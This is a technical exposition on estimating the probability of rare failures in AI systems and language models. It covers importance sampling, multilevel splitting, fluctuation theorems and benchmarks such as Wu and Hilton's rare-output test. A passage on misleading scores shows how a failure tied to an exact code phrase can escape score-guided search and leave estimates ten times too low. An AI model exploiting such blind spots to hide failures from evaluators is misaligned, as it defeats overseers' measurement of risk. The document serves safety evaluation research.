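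A computer has to use discrete steps, which increases the computation needed. Guo and colleagues' bound for annealed importance sampling grows with A²/ε⁴ and with the number of dimensions. Both bounds assume smooth energy functions on a continuous space, so they do not directly apply to text, which is discrete, or to an energy that jumps to infinity at the boundary between success and failure.

The action can be very large. Guo and colleagues examined a target with two equal Gaussian peaks a distance m apart, using a common interpolation that gradually removes the penalty on values far from zero. For large m, the action grows at least as fast as m⁴e^(m²/40), because probability has to cross from one peak to the other late in the process. At m = 30, the exponential factor alone is about 6 billion.

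In an experiment on a two-dimensional target with four peaks, annealed importance sampling returned 0.204 times the true normalising constant, with a standard deviation of only 0.0008 between estimates. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the fivefold error. Four alternative methods, which follow a path that gradually turns noise into samples of the target, averaged between 0.92 and 1.00 times the true value. However, following that path requires quantities that have no simple formula, and for two of the four methods the proven bound on computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

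### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) was an early application to machine learning. It estimates how often simulated vehicles fail when conditions such as wind or the shape of a track vary at random. A simulator computes a safety score for each set of conditions, and a score at or below a threshold counts as a failure. The paper assumes that the distribution of these conditions is known.

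The method starts with N samples from the input distribution and penalises each one by e^(−β × margin), where the margin is how far its score is above the threshold. Failures have no penalty. At each stage, the algorithm does the following:

1. It raises β just enough for the normalising constant to shrink by roughly a fixed factor. With a factor of 10, a failure probability of 10^-5 takes about five stages.
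2. It resamples the conditions in proportion to their new weights, so that those closer to failure multiply.
3. It moves each sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient of the safety score to steer towards failure.
4. It trains a neural network to transform the samples into an approximately standard Gaussian shape, which makes successive distributions overlap more.
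5. It estimates the ratio between the new normalising constant and the previous one.

The process stops once a large enough share of the samples are failures. The estimated failure probability is the product of all the ratios and that final share. Multilevel splitting has the same structure but uses a hard threshold at each stage instead of a gradual penalty.

Step 5 uses bridge sampling, which draws samples from both distributions it compares. Without the neural network's transformation, the estimate is the average of e^(−w/2) over the old samples divided by the average of e^(w/2) over the new ones, where w is the work of changing the penalty. In the earlier two-state system, where the energy of B jumps from 0 to ln 9, the first average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and the second is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Their ratio is 5/9, the correct value. The samples from the new distribution correspond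 to the refolding runs in the RNA experiments. The Markov chain can produce them because each stage is close enough to the last.

If the chains mix well and N is large, the computation needed for a given precision grows only as (ln p)², compared with 1/p for direct sampling. Sinha and colleagues tested the method with 50,000 to 100,000 simulator queries per estimate and gave the other methods the same number of queries. The table lists relative errors calculated from their mean-square errors over ten trials.

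| Simulated system | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 landing | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 landing | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10^-5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10^-6 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

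Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's neural network controller for a range of starting positions, but only at zero starting speed. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, the controller sometimes failed. The failure region was so irregular that splitting did worse than counting.

The last two systems are neural networks that drive a simulated racing car from images. Their average rewards were almost the same, 903 and 899, but the network with the lower average was less than half as likely to have a disastrous run. The figures for these two networks are the least certain. A simulation took up to a minute, so the reference values come from only 2 million direct samples, which contained roughly 50 failures of one network and 19 of the other. The errors in the table for these networks therefore include only the scatter between trials.

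These systems had at most 100 continuous variables, and the simulator or a fitted approximation supplied the gradients. Text changes by whole tokens, so it has no gradient of this kind. Some language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026 use other methods from the same family. Liu and colleagues use a relative of splitting, and Dorman and colleagues run Markov chains over whole responses.

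## Which assumptions an AI system violates, and which of them matter

A language model completely violates detailed balance when it writes a response. It has no useful stationary distribution, and it lacks the Markov property if its state is only the latest token. Researchers can still estimate its failure probability, because the sampling algorithm can have these properties even if the model does not. But the estimate will be wrong if the method cannot reach some of the failures, or if a saved state leaves out something that affects what happens next.

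### Detailed balance

Hack and colleagues proved the Jarzynski equality for Markov chains with finitely many states. They assumed that every state has a positive starting probability and that each transition rule can eventually lead from any state to any other, which gives the rule exactly one stationary distribution. Like the earlier proof, theirs does not need detailed balance, but the Crooks theorem does unless the reverse process uses a specially built chain.

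A system can have a stationary distribution and still violate detailed balance. For example, suppose a system has three states, A, B and C, arranged in a circle, and each jump goes clockwise (A to B, B to C or C to A) with probability 0.7 and anticlockwise with probability 0.3. The stationary distribution gives each state probability 1/3. Detailed balance fails because, in the stationary state, 7/30 of all jumps go from A to B and only 3/30 go from B to A.

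Suppose the system starts with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The matching energies are ln 2, ln 3 and ln 6, with a normalising constant of 1. Every state's energy switches to ln 3, the system jumps once, and the energies return to their original values. ΔF is therefore 0, so the average of e^(−W) should be 1.

| Path | Probability | e^(−W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.350 | 2/3 | 0.233 |
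| A to C | 0.150 | 1/3 | 0.050 |
| B to C | 0.233 | 1/2 | 0.117 |
| B to A | 0.100 | 3/2 | 0.150 |
| C to A | 0.117 | 3 | 0.350 |
| C to B | 0.050 | 2 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 1, so the Jarzynski equality holds exactly.

The Crooks theorem fails. Work ln(3/2) occurs only on the path from A to B, which has probability 0.35. The sequence of energies is the same in either direction, so the reverse process is identical to the forward one. Work −ln(3/2) occurs only on the path from B to A, which has probability 0.1. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3.5, but the theorem requires 1.5.

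The theorem holds again with a different reverse chain, called the dual. The dual's probability of jumping from y to x is the original probability of jumping from x to y, multiplied by the stationary probability of x and divided by that of y. Here the stationary probabilities are equal, so the dual swaps 0.7 and 0.3. The path from B to A now has probability 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.233, and the ratio 0.35/0.233 is 1.5.

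The dual chain is statistically the same as the original chain run backwards in its stationary state. If the original chain satisfies detailed balance, the dual is identical to it. Hack and colleagues also use the dual to prove the Jarzynski equality, but using the equality doesn't require running the dual.

### Text generation has no natural reverse

The system in the three-state example can undo any jump, but a language model only adds tokens. Every reversed path therefore has probability zero, and the ratio in the Crooks theorem is undefined, as with the ordinary traffic light.

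*An integral fluctuation theorem for systems with unidirectional transitions* (2014) shows that an exact average still exists when some jumps go only one way, but for a different quantity. That quantity combines the entropy production of the two-way jumps with a term that depends on how long the system stays in the states at either end of the one-way jumps. *Integral Fluctuation Theorems for Stochastic Resetting Systems* (2017) compares the motion of a particle that keeps jumping back to a fixed site with an invented process in which those jumps go the other way.

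For text, the dual process deletes the last token at every step. Deletion is deterministic because the full text contains every earlier state. If the deletions start from the model's distribution of finished texts, each reversed path is as probable as its forward path, so the entropy production is always zero. If they start only from failures, the integral theorem reduces to the statement that a fraction p of all texts are failures. Neither result helps estimate p.

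*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) defines a reverse process differently, by feeding the reversed text to the same model. The entropy production is the log probability of the original text minus that of the reversed text. Sagawa measured it on about 500 texts of 120 tokens generated by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The values were large, mostly because reversed text is ungrammatical. For example, "This is a book" becomes "book a is This".

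Reversing the order of whole sentences avoids this problem. Sagawa had five newer models write short stories and lists of unrelated facts, then scored the texts with GPT-2. The stories had significantly higher entropy production than the lists in three of the five sets, and in all five when Sagawa scored them with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

Comparing a text's probability with that of the same sentences in reverse order can reveal something about how a model treats the order of events, but the fluctuation theorem for this comparison is true almost by definition. Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, points out that any one-to-one rearrangement of texts satisfies the integral fluctuation theorem. The average of P(rearranged text)/P(text) over the model's own texts is the sum of P(rearranged text) over all texts, which is 1. Swapping only the second and third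 sentences would also satisfy the theorem, so it gives no reason to prefer one rearrangement as the true reverse.

Taguchi also scored Sagawa's texts with their sentences in every possible order. The original order usually stood out, but only 8 to 15% of that effect was due to the causal order of events, assuming Sagawa's labels for the texts were right.

### Failures that a method cannot reach

One-way behaviour can break the Jarzynski equality too. Murashita, Funo and Ueda (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Equalities in Absolutely Irreversible Processes*, call a process absolutely irreversible if the reverse process can follow paths whose forward versions have probability zero. They proved a corrected equality:

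⟨e^(−σ)⟩ = 1 − λ

Here σ is the entropy production, and λ is the probability that the reverse process follows a path that the forward process never takes.

The paper's example is a gas of one particle that starts in the left half of a box. Removing the wall lets the particle spread through the whole box. The work W is zero and ΔF is −ln 2, so the average of e^(−(W−ΔF)) is 1/2 instead of 1. In the reverse process, the particle starts anywhere in the box and the wall is put back. Half of the time this traps the particle on the right, where no forward path begins, so λ is 1/2 and the corrected equality holds.

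The equation also holds for text generation if the model itself serves as the reverse process, but it becomes trivial. All the reverse paths add tokens, and the forward process could match them only by removing tokens, which it never does. So λ is 1, and both sides of the equation are zero.

The correction is more informative about importance sampling, because Murashita and colleagues allow any reference distribution in place of the reverse process. If the forward process is the proposal distribution and the reference is the original distribution restricted to failures, λ is the share of the failure probability p that comes from failures the proposal can never produce. The average estimate is then p(1 − λ) instead of p.

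Suppose a model fails with probability 10^-6, and 90% of this probability comes from responses in a language that the modified model never uses. The average estimate will be 10^-7, and more samples will not change it. Multiplying by 10 would correct the error, but the analyst would need a representative sample of the original model's failures to know that factor. In a physics experiment, researchers can measure λ by running the reverse process.

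Whether a proposal can reach every failure depends partly on sampling settings. Sagawa notes that the softmax, the usual formula for token probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. Top-k sampling, a common setting, gives zero probability to all but the k most probable tokens. If the proposal uses top-k sampling and the deployed model does not, λ may be positive.

### The system and the sampler

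In Markov chain Monte Carlo on text, the model adds one token at a time, and the sampler replaces one complete response with another. Detailed balance can hold for the sampler's steps even though it fails for the model's token-by-token steps.

Suppose that after "the cat", a model writes "sat" with probability 0.6 and "slept" with probability 0.3, and then stops. A sampler repeatedly deletes the last word and has the model write a new one. In the stationary state, jumps from "the cat sat" to "the cat slept" occur in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3, and jumps back occur in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6. Each jump is as frequent as its reverse, so the sampler satisfies detailed balance.

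Dorman and colleagues use this kind of move and reject some of the new endings so that the chain obeys detailed balance for a tilted distribution. Because the analyst chooses the sampler, they can prove that it obeys detailed balance without measuring anything about the model.

The sampler does not need detailed balance, because annealed importance sampling only requires moves that leave the current distribution unchanged. A slow sampler can miss a group of failures even if it satisfies detailed balance.

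### Why common behaviour does not determine rare failures

For AI systems in general, no symmetry can give the probability of a rare failure from the frequency of ordinary behaviour. Two models can behave identically except on one prompt in a million, where one fails and the other does not. Any formula that used only their behaviour on the other prompts would give both the same failure probability.

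The Crooks theorem relates common and rare values of work only because reversing a path changes the sign of its work, and the amount of work determines how much more probable the path is than its reverse. A harm score has neither property. A grade of 0.75 from Angell and colleagues' judge has no negative counterpart, and reversing the order of the sentences in a harmful text will often leave it about as harmful.

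Sagawa's sentence reversal shows what an exact symmetry would provide. Among texts drawn from the model, those with an entropy production of 5 are e^5, or about 148, times as common as those with −5. This ratio compares texts that are more probable under the model in their original order with texts that are more probable in reverse. It does not give the probability that a text contains, say, instructions for making a weapon.

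An analyst can make work depend on harm by building the harm score into the energy function, as in annealed importance sampling. The Crooks theorem then applies to a sampler that obeys detailed balance, but the reverse runs are still hard to start.

### Detailed balance in language-model agents

Some agents revisit earlier states, and their behaviour may be roughly reversible. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents whose state was a single word or formula. In one task, a model was given a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and asked for another such word, which became the next state. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13, but GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough for a statistical test. In the other main task, an agent using several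 models proposed formulas to fit data, making 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas.

For each task, the team fitted a number called a potential to every state. Under detailed balance, the logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward transition probabilities between two states equals the difference in their potentials. The team measured the correlation between the log ratios and the potential differences, and compared it with two controls with similar numbers of transitions. One control sent the transitions to random destinations, and the other simulated a process that obeys detailed balance.

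| Task | Measured correlation | Random destinations | Detailed balance imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, GPT-5 Nano | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Formulas | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random numbers, GPT-5 Nano | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random numbers, Qwen2.5 models | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the states were meaningless strings of random numbers. The word and formula agents came much closer to detailed balance than these did, so the fitting method alone does not explain the result. But both agents fell short of what exact detailed balance would have produced.

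If detailed balance held exactly, an analyst could use it to calculate how common a rare state is relative to a common one. Suppose an agent moves from state f to state g with probability 0.01 and from g back to f with probability 1. Then g would be a hundredth as common as f in the long run. Three consecutive steps with this ratio would lead to a state a millionth as common as the first, and the analyst could measure each step separately by starting the agent in the relevant state.

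The measurements do not justify relying on detailed balance for rare failures. Song and colleagues found systematic deviations from it among rare words, which have a high potential. About 87% of the distinct transitions between formulas and 93% of those between words appeared in one direction only. The correlations exclude these one-way transitions, although most of them passed a weaker test of compatibility with the fitted potential.

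These agents also kept only a small amount of information between steps. An agent that keeps a growing transcript never returns to an earlier state, so it cannot satisfy detailed balance. Song and colleagues expect the description to lose its meaning for agents that use tools heavily or interact extensively with an outside environment. Even an exact result would measure how often a long-running agent visits a state, which can differ from the probability that the agent fails during one task.

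### Sampling temperature is not physical temperature

Language model software divides the model's raw score for each token by a temperature, τ, before converting the scores into probabilities. Lowering τ shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. The formula looks like the one for a physical system in equilibrium, but the software applies it separately to each choice of token, whereas a physical temperature applies to the energy of a whole state.

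Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, "no, thanks" with 0.25 and "no, never" with 0.25. At τ = 0.5, the software squares the token probabilities and renormalises them at each step. The first word is still equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and each ending after "no" still has probability 0.5, so the probabilities of the three answers don't change. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers and renormalising would instead give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

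Changing the sampling temperature produces a different random process with its own failure probability, not the equilibrium distribution of the same energy function at another temperature. A model at high temperature can still serve as a proposal distribution for the same model at a lower one, because software can compute the token probabilities at both settings.

An AI system also has no heat bath. Sagawa's entropy production does not measure the heat the computer gives off, but under certain assumptions about the hardware it is a lower bound on the computer's physical entropy production. How close the two are is unknown.

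### What counts as the state

A chain whose state is only the latest token lacks the Markov property, because the next token also depends on earlier ones. A model will continue "the capital of France is" and "my favourite colour is" differently, although both end in "is".

Treating the whole context as the state restores the Markov property, because the model computes the probability of the next token from that context alone. Sagawa notes that the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token, can also serve as the state. Both states grow with every token, which violates the assumption in Sagawa's framework that the state has a fixed size. Rare-event methods do not need that assumption.

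An agent's context may not capture its full state. Two agents can have identical transcripts while their computers hold different files or run different background programs. The full state has to include everything in the environment that can affect later events.

An estimate that relies on restarting saved runs can be badly wrong if the saved state is incomplete. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs reach a checkpoint. In half of these, an earlier command has left a program running in the background, and 20% of the runs with this program go on to fail. No other runs fail, so the failure probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. If the analyst saves only the transcripts and restarts them on a clean computer, the program is gone and no run fails, so the estimate is zero however many times the analyst repeats the restarts.

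### Four abilities

An analyst may be able to simulate a system, restart it from a saved state, compute the probability of a given trajectory, or name a distribution that a Markov chain leaves unchanged. These abilities are separate. Each rare-event method needs only some of them, and which ones depends on the method.

| Method | Simulate | Restart | Compute trajectory probabilities | Know a stationary distribution |
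|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Multilevel splitting | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Importance sampling from a modified model | Yes, the modified model | No | Yes, for both models | No |
| MCMC or annealed importance sampling with rewritten endings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the sampler |

The last row assumes that the original model writes the new endings. The token probabilities then cancel when the sampler decides whether to accept a change, so the analyst needs only the scores and the rule for choosing where to cut. If another model writes the endings, the analyst needs the token probabilities from both models.

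Anyone who can run a language model on their own computers has the first three abilities. If a company offers only finished responses over the internet, outsiders can simulate its model but not compute the probabilities. They can restart it only if the service will continue a partly written response. Each restart has to use new random numbers, since the same ones would reproduce the same ending.

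A finished response stays finished, which violates Hack and colleagues' assumption that the chain can get from any state to any other. Because finished responses never change, any distribution over them is stationary, so the model's stationary distribution is no use here. Their theorem suits other systems, such as a learner that keeps adapting to new data. The energy is then the learner's loss, a measure of its error, and work is the change in loss when the data change. Hack and colleagues caution that a simple Markov model would not capture learning that involves long-term memory.

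The probability of an agent's trajectory includes the probabilities of everything the environment does, which an analyst rarely knows. Importance sampling can avoid this problem, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the importance weight if it responds to the same actions in the same way for both the original and modified agents. This leaves only the probabilities of the two agents' actions. Importance sampling can therefore work in an environment that nobody can restart, such as a live website, where splitting cannot.

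## Multilevel splitting and failures caused by rare inputs

Some failures depend mainly on the input. For a model that always outputs its most probable token, the failure probability is the share of the input distribution that triggers the failure. Multilevel splitting can estimate this share without importance weights. It requires a known input distribution, a score function that measures how close each input is to causing a failure, and a way to make small random changes to an input.

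*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) dates splitting to the 1950s. Adaptive versions followed in the 2000s under several names, including adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation.

### The algorithm

The analyst first chooses a number of samples N and a rising series of score levels, the last of which is the threshold for failure. The algorithm then goes as follows:

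1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution, run the system on each, and compute the scores.
2. Record the fraction of inputs that reach the next level, and discard the rest.
3. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Vary each copy with a number of MCMC steps. Each step proposes a small change, such as replacing one token of a prompt, and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule for the input distribution. It always rejects a change that would take the score below the current level.
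5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining levels, stopping after step 2 at the last one.
6. Multiply the recorded fractions.

The product estimates the failure probability because reaching the last level requires reaching every level before it. Without step 4, no copy could score higher than the best of the original N inputs.

Suppose the score is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the score exceeds 4.75, which happens with probability 10^-6. With levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, a tenth of all inputs reach the first level, and a tenth of the inputs that reach each level also reach the next. If 1,000 samples are used per level, about 100 reach the next one, and each recorded fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the samples at every level were independent draws, the six relative variances would add up to about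 0.054, for a relative error of 23%. Direct sampling would need about 1.9 × 10^7 runs to reach the same relative error.

The six levels use 6,000 samples, but most of these take more than one run because the system must run again at every MCMC step to score the proposed change. With 100 steps per copy, the five rounds of copying take about 500,000 runs, which is 37 times fewer than counting needs. Using fewer steps would require fewer runs, but the copies would resemble one another and the error would exceed 23%.

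More closely spaced levels reduce the error. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) gives the limiting relative error for very many levels as √(−ln p/N), which is about 12% in this example. Bréhier and colleagues studied a version that replaces only the few lowest-scoring samples at each iteration, and found that replacing one at a time is the most efficient. Ignoring the computation needed for sorting, a relative error of ε then takes about ((ln p)² − ln p)/ε² samples. For an error of 10%, that is about 20,000 samples at p = 10^-6 and 45,000 at p = 10^-9, compared with 10^8 and 10^11 for direct sampling. These figures for splitting assume exact draws from the distribution above each level, so they are a best case.

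### Splitting as a chain of free-energy differences

Splitting moves from ordinary behaviour to failure in stages, as annealed importance sampling does, but uses hard thresholds instead of gradual penalties. Let the energy Eₖ(x) equal the original energy if x reaches level k, and infinity if it does not. The ratio of normalising constants Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ is then the probability of reaching level k given that x has reached level k − 1. The average of e^(−w) at each level, where w is the work, is the fraction of samples from level k − 1 that reach level k. Each conditional probability of 0.1 adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the free-energy difference, so six of them add about 13.8.

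With these thresholds, annealed importance sampling would be no better than counting. Each run follows a single input, which would have about a one in ten chance of surviving each level, so only about one run in a million would finish with a weight above zero. Splitting avoids this by resampling, which replaces each input that drops out with a copy of a survivor. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) classifies the fixed-level algorithm as a standard form of sequential Monte Carlo, a class of methods that weight, resample and move a population of samples.

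### Fixed and adaptive levels

Good levels are hard to choose in advance because the analyst rarely knows how the scores are distributed. If two levels are too far apart, no sample reaches the higher one and the method returns an estimate of zero. An adaptive algorithm uses the current scores to set the next level so that a chosen fraction of the samples survives. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) reports that, with many samples, the adaptive version has the same variance as the best possible fixed levels.

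With fixed levels, the estimate of p is unbiased even if the MCMC steps mix poorly. As with the Jarzynski equality, this is because the first samples come exactly from the input distribution and every later move leaves the current restricted distribution unchanged. Splitting can also follow a random process through time, but then whether the estimate is unbiased depends more on the details of the simulation. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) cites a proof of unbiasedness for fixed levels by Amrein and Künsch (2011), but explains that existing implementations for continuous-time processes are generally biased.

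With adaptive levels, the same samples determine both the level and the algorithm's next step, which could bias the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues proved that the estimate is still unbiased if every replacement is an independent, exact draw from the distribution above the level and no two samples have the same score. Using MCMC instead of exact draws introduces a bias, which disappears as the number of MCMC steps grows. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that the estimate is unbiased without exact draws when the samples are paths of a Markov chain, whatever the score function. That case includes splitting a response while the model is still writing it, as Liu and colleagues do with a related method.

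### Misleading scores

An unbiased estimate can be far too low in almost every experiment. Suppose a model fails with probability 10^-6, and a tenth of this probability comes from prompts that the algorithm can reach gradually, by finding prompts with higher and higher scores. The rest comes from prompts that contain an exact code phrase, and a prompt with most of the phrase scores no higher than an ordinary one.

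Only about one experiment in 1,100 has a prompt with the full phrase among its first 1,000 inputs. In the others, nothing draws the samples towards the phrase, so they move towards the gradual failures and the estimate is near 10^-7. An experiment that does start with the phrase gives an estimate near 10^-3. The average over many experiments is correct, but an analyst who ran ten would probably get similar answers from all of them, each about a tenth of the true probability.

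As in annealed importance sampling, poor mixing can have the same effect even when the score is sound. If an early level happens to discard every input that could have led to one group of failures, small changes to the remaining inputs may never reach that group.

The score therefore has to define the failure and, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, also rank samples by how close they are to failing. The ideal score for a partly written response would be its probability of ending in failure. Before the first token, this is the same failure probability we are trying to estimate, so computing the ideal score includes solving the original problem.

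### Image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), several years before the language-model experiments. They wanted an alternative to formal verification, a way to prove that no input in a given region causes an error. Verification required too much computation for large networks, and when it found an error, it didn't measure how common such errors were.

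In the image experiments, the input distribution consists of random small changes to the pixels of one picture. The score is the margin by which the strongest wrong label beats the correct one, so the network misclassifies the picture when the score reaches zero. For some pictures, none of these changes causes an error, and the levels would keep rising without ever reaching the threshold. The algorithm therefore stops and returns a probability estimate of zero once the running product falls below a chosen minimum. Because the product can only shrink, the estimate would also have been below that minimum if the algorithm had continued.

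The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already checked 500 kinds of error and shown that 172 were possible and 328 were not. Splitting found an example of all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10^10 samples missed eight of the rarest errors and took about three minutes per kind of error, while splitting typically took three seconds.

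These experiments used 10,000 samples and 1,000 MCMC steps per copy, or 10 million network runs per level. At that rate, estimating a failure probability of 10^-6 would take about 50 million runs, with an ideal relative error of 7%. Direct sampling would need about 190 million runs to match that error, only four times as many. Splitting saves far more runs when failures are extremely rare. For a probability of 10^-12, it would need about 110 million runs, while direct sampling would need about 9 × 10^13.

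The estimates matched direct sampling on images of handwritten digits and small photographs wherever errors were common enough to count. Each photograph has about four times as many pixel values as a digit image, and the method needed more MCMC steps to reach the same accuracy on the photographs. The method also worked on a network with about two million parameters, although memory limits reduced the population to 300 samples.

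Webb and colleagues then used the estimates to follow a digit classifier through training meant to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors under changes of up to 0.2 became rarer, but after about 20 rounds of training, errors under changes of up to 0.3 became more common.

They caution that the method may be unsuitable when somebody is trying to cause a failure. An attacker needs only one bad input, and the bad inputs may have a total probability below the chosen minimum, or even zero.

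### A benchmark for rare outputs

Searching and checking are both harder for text than for images, since a prompt changes by whole tokens. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark with known correct answers. The "failure" is a harmless event in which a small language model scores a particular token above every other possible next token. The prompts come from eight input distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal strings, each of which draws its tokens independently.

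For each distribution and each of three models, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and counted how often each token was the model's top-ranked output. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was limited to roughly the computation of 2^16 (65,536) model runs, so direct sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

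Two of the four methods use importance sampling over prompts. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling estimates how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability). It then draws tokens with higher estimates more often, but still samples each position independently. It therefore misses the effects of token combinations, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time and favours prompts with a high target logit.

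The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary prompts, so they do not need to find a failure. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap would close. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's final activation, the list of 512 numbers from which the model computes the logits. QLD splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, turning 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

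For example, suppose the target wins only when a one-in-30,000 part occurs with a one-in-30,000 remainder. If the two are independent, this happens with probability 1.1 × 10^-9. A sample of 65,536 activations would contain about two examples of each but almost certainly no example of both together. QLD would combine them into about four or five artificial failures, and dividing by the 4.3 billion possible combinations gives roughly the right answer. But the estimate is too low if the rare part and the rare remainder tend to occur together, and too high if they never do.

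Wu and Hilton found that both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than QLD, and that QLD was more accurate than the Gaussian method, which was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The gradient method did better on smaller models and the Markov chain on larger ones. But many raw estimates were zero, which their error measure could not handle. So before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which nobody has for a real rare failure.

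Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the QLD code and repeated the comparison with raw estimates and a loss function that allows zeros. QLD had a much lower average loss than either importance-sampling method, because the importance samplers often found no prompt that produced the target.

Wu and Hilton saw a reason to pursue extrapolation even when importance sampling performed better. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to the input. No feasible search will find an input with a given code, so importance sampling fails. But treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the code's probability.

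The benchmark is far from realistic. Its prompts are strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton point out that a single-token event can also represent a more complex failure, such as the model writing buggy code, if a second model reads the code and answers yes or no to whether it has a bug.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), runs the splitting algorithm on final activations instead of prompts. Activations are points in a continuous space, so the algorithm can change them by tiny amounts. The score is the target's logit minus the largest other logit, and the threshold is zero.

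The method first records 65,536 activations from ordinary prompts. It rescales them to remove correlations and equalise their spread, then fits a probability distribution to the result. It then runs multilevel splitting with 2,000 activations at a time and 900 MCMC steps per level. Each step uses the gradient of the fitted distribution to keep activations close to typical values and rejects any move that falls below the current level.

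GA-AMLS beat the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it usually overestimates. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. Its lead under the first loss depends partly on the rarest tokens, where the benchmark's reference probabilities are least certain. At a probability of 10^-9, 2^32 prompts produce only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD under the first loss.

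The largest weakness of GA-AMLS is the fitted distribution. The method estimates how often the target would win if activations came from this distribution, which may differ from how often the target wins on real prompts. More samples and MCMC steps make the estimate more precise, but they don't reduce this difference.

The difference can be very large because the fit relies on ordinary activations, while the answer depends on extreme ones. The method assumes that each rescaled coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. A value above 5 has probability 0.002 under this distribution and 0.0000003 under a standard Gaussian, a ratio of about 7,000. Parulekar and Liu tested several distributions on 12 target tokens, using random hexadecimal prompts and the two-layer model.

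| Assumed distribution of each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

The choice made little difference on the other two input distributions tested. On the hexadecimal prompts, a version that allows several coordinates to be extreme at once also reduced the default's 8% to zero, which suggests that assuming independence causes some of the error.

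Poor mixing does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. The MCMC scores became uncorrelated within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available. Repeating a calculation usually changed the estimate by less than a factor of 1.3, while the errors varied from token to token by factors of about 5 to more than 1,000. So close agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that the fitted distribution is right.

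Parulekar and Liu tuned the method on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which are large enough to check by counting. That procedure is fair, but it doesn't show whether the same curve fits at 10^-9. The algorithm may also reach activations that no prompt could produce. All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, so we don't know how the method would behave on a large modern model.

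### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied subset simulation to much larger models. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and responses, so it works on models that outsiders can reach only over the internet.

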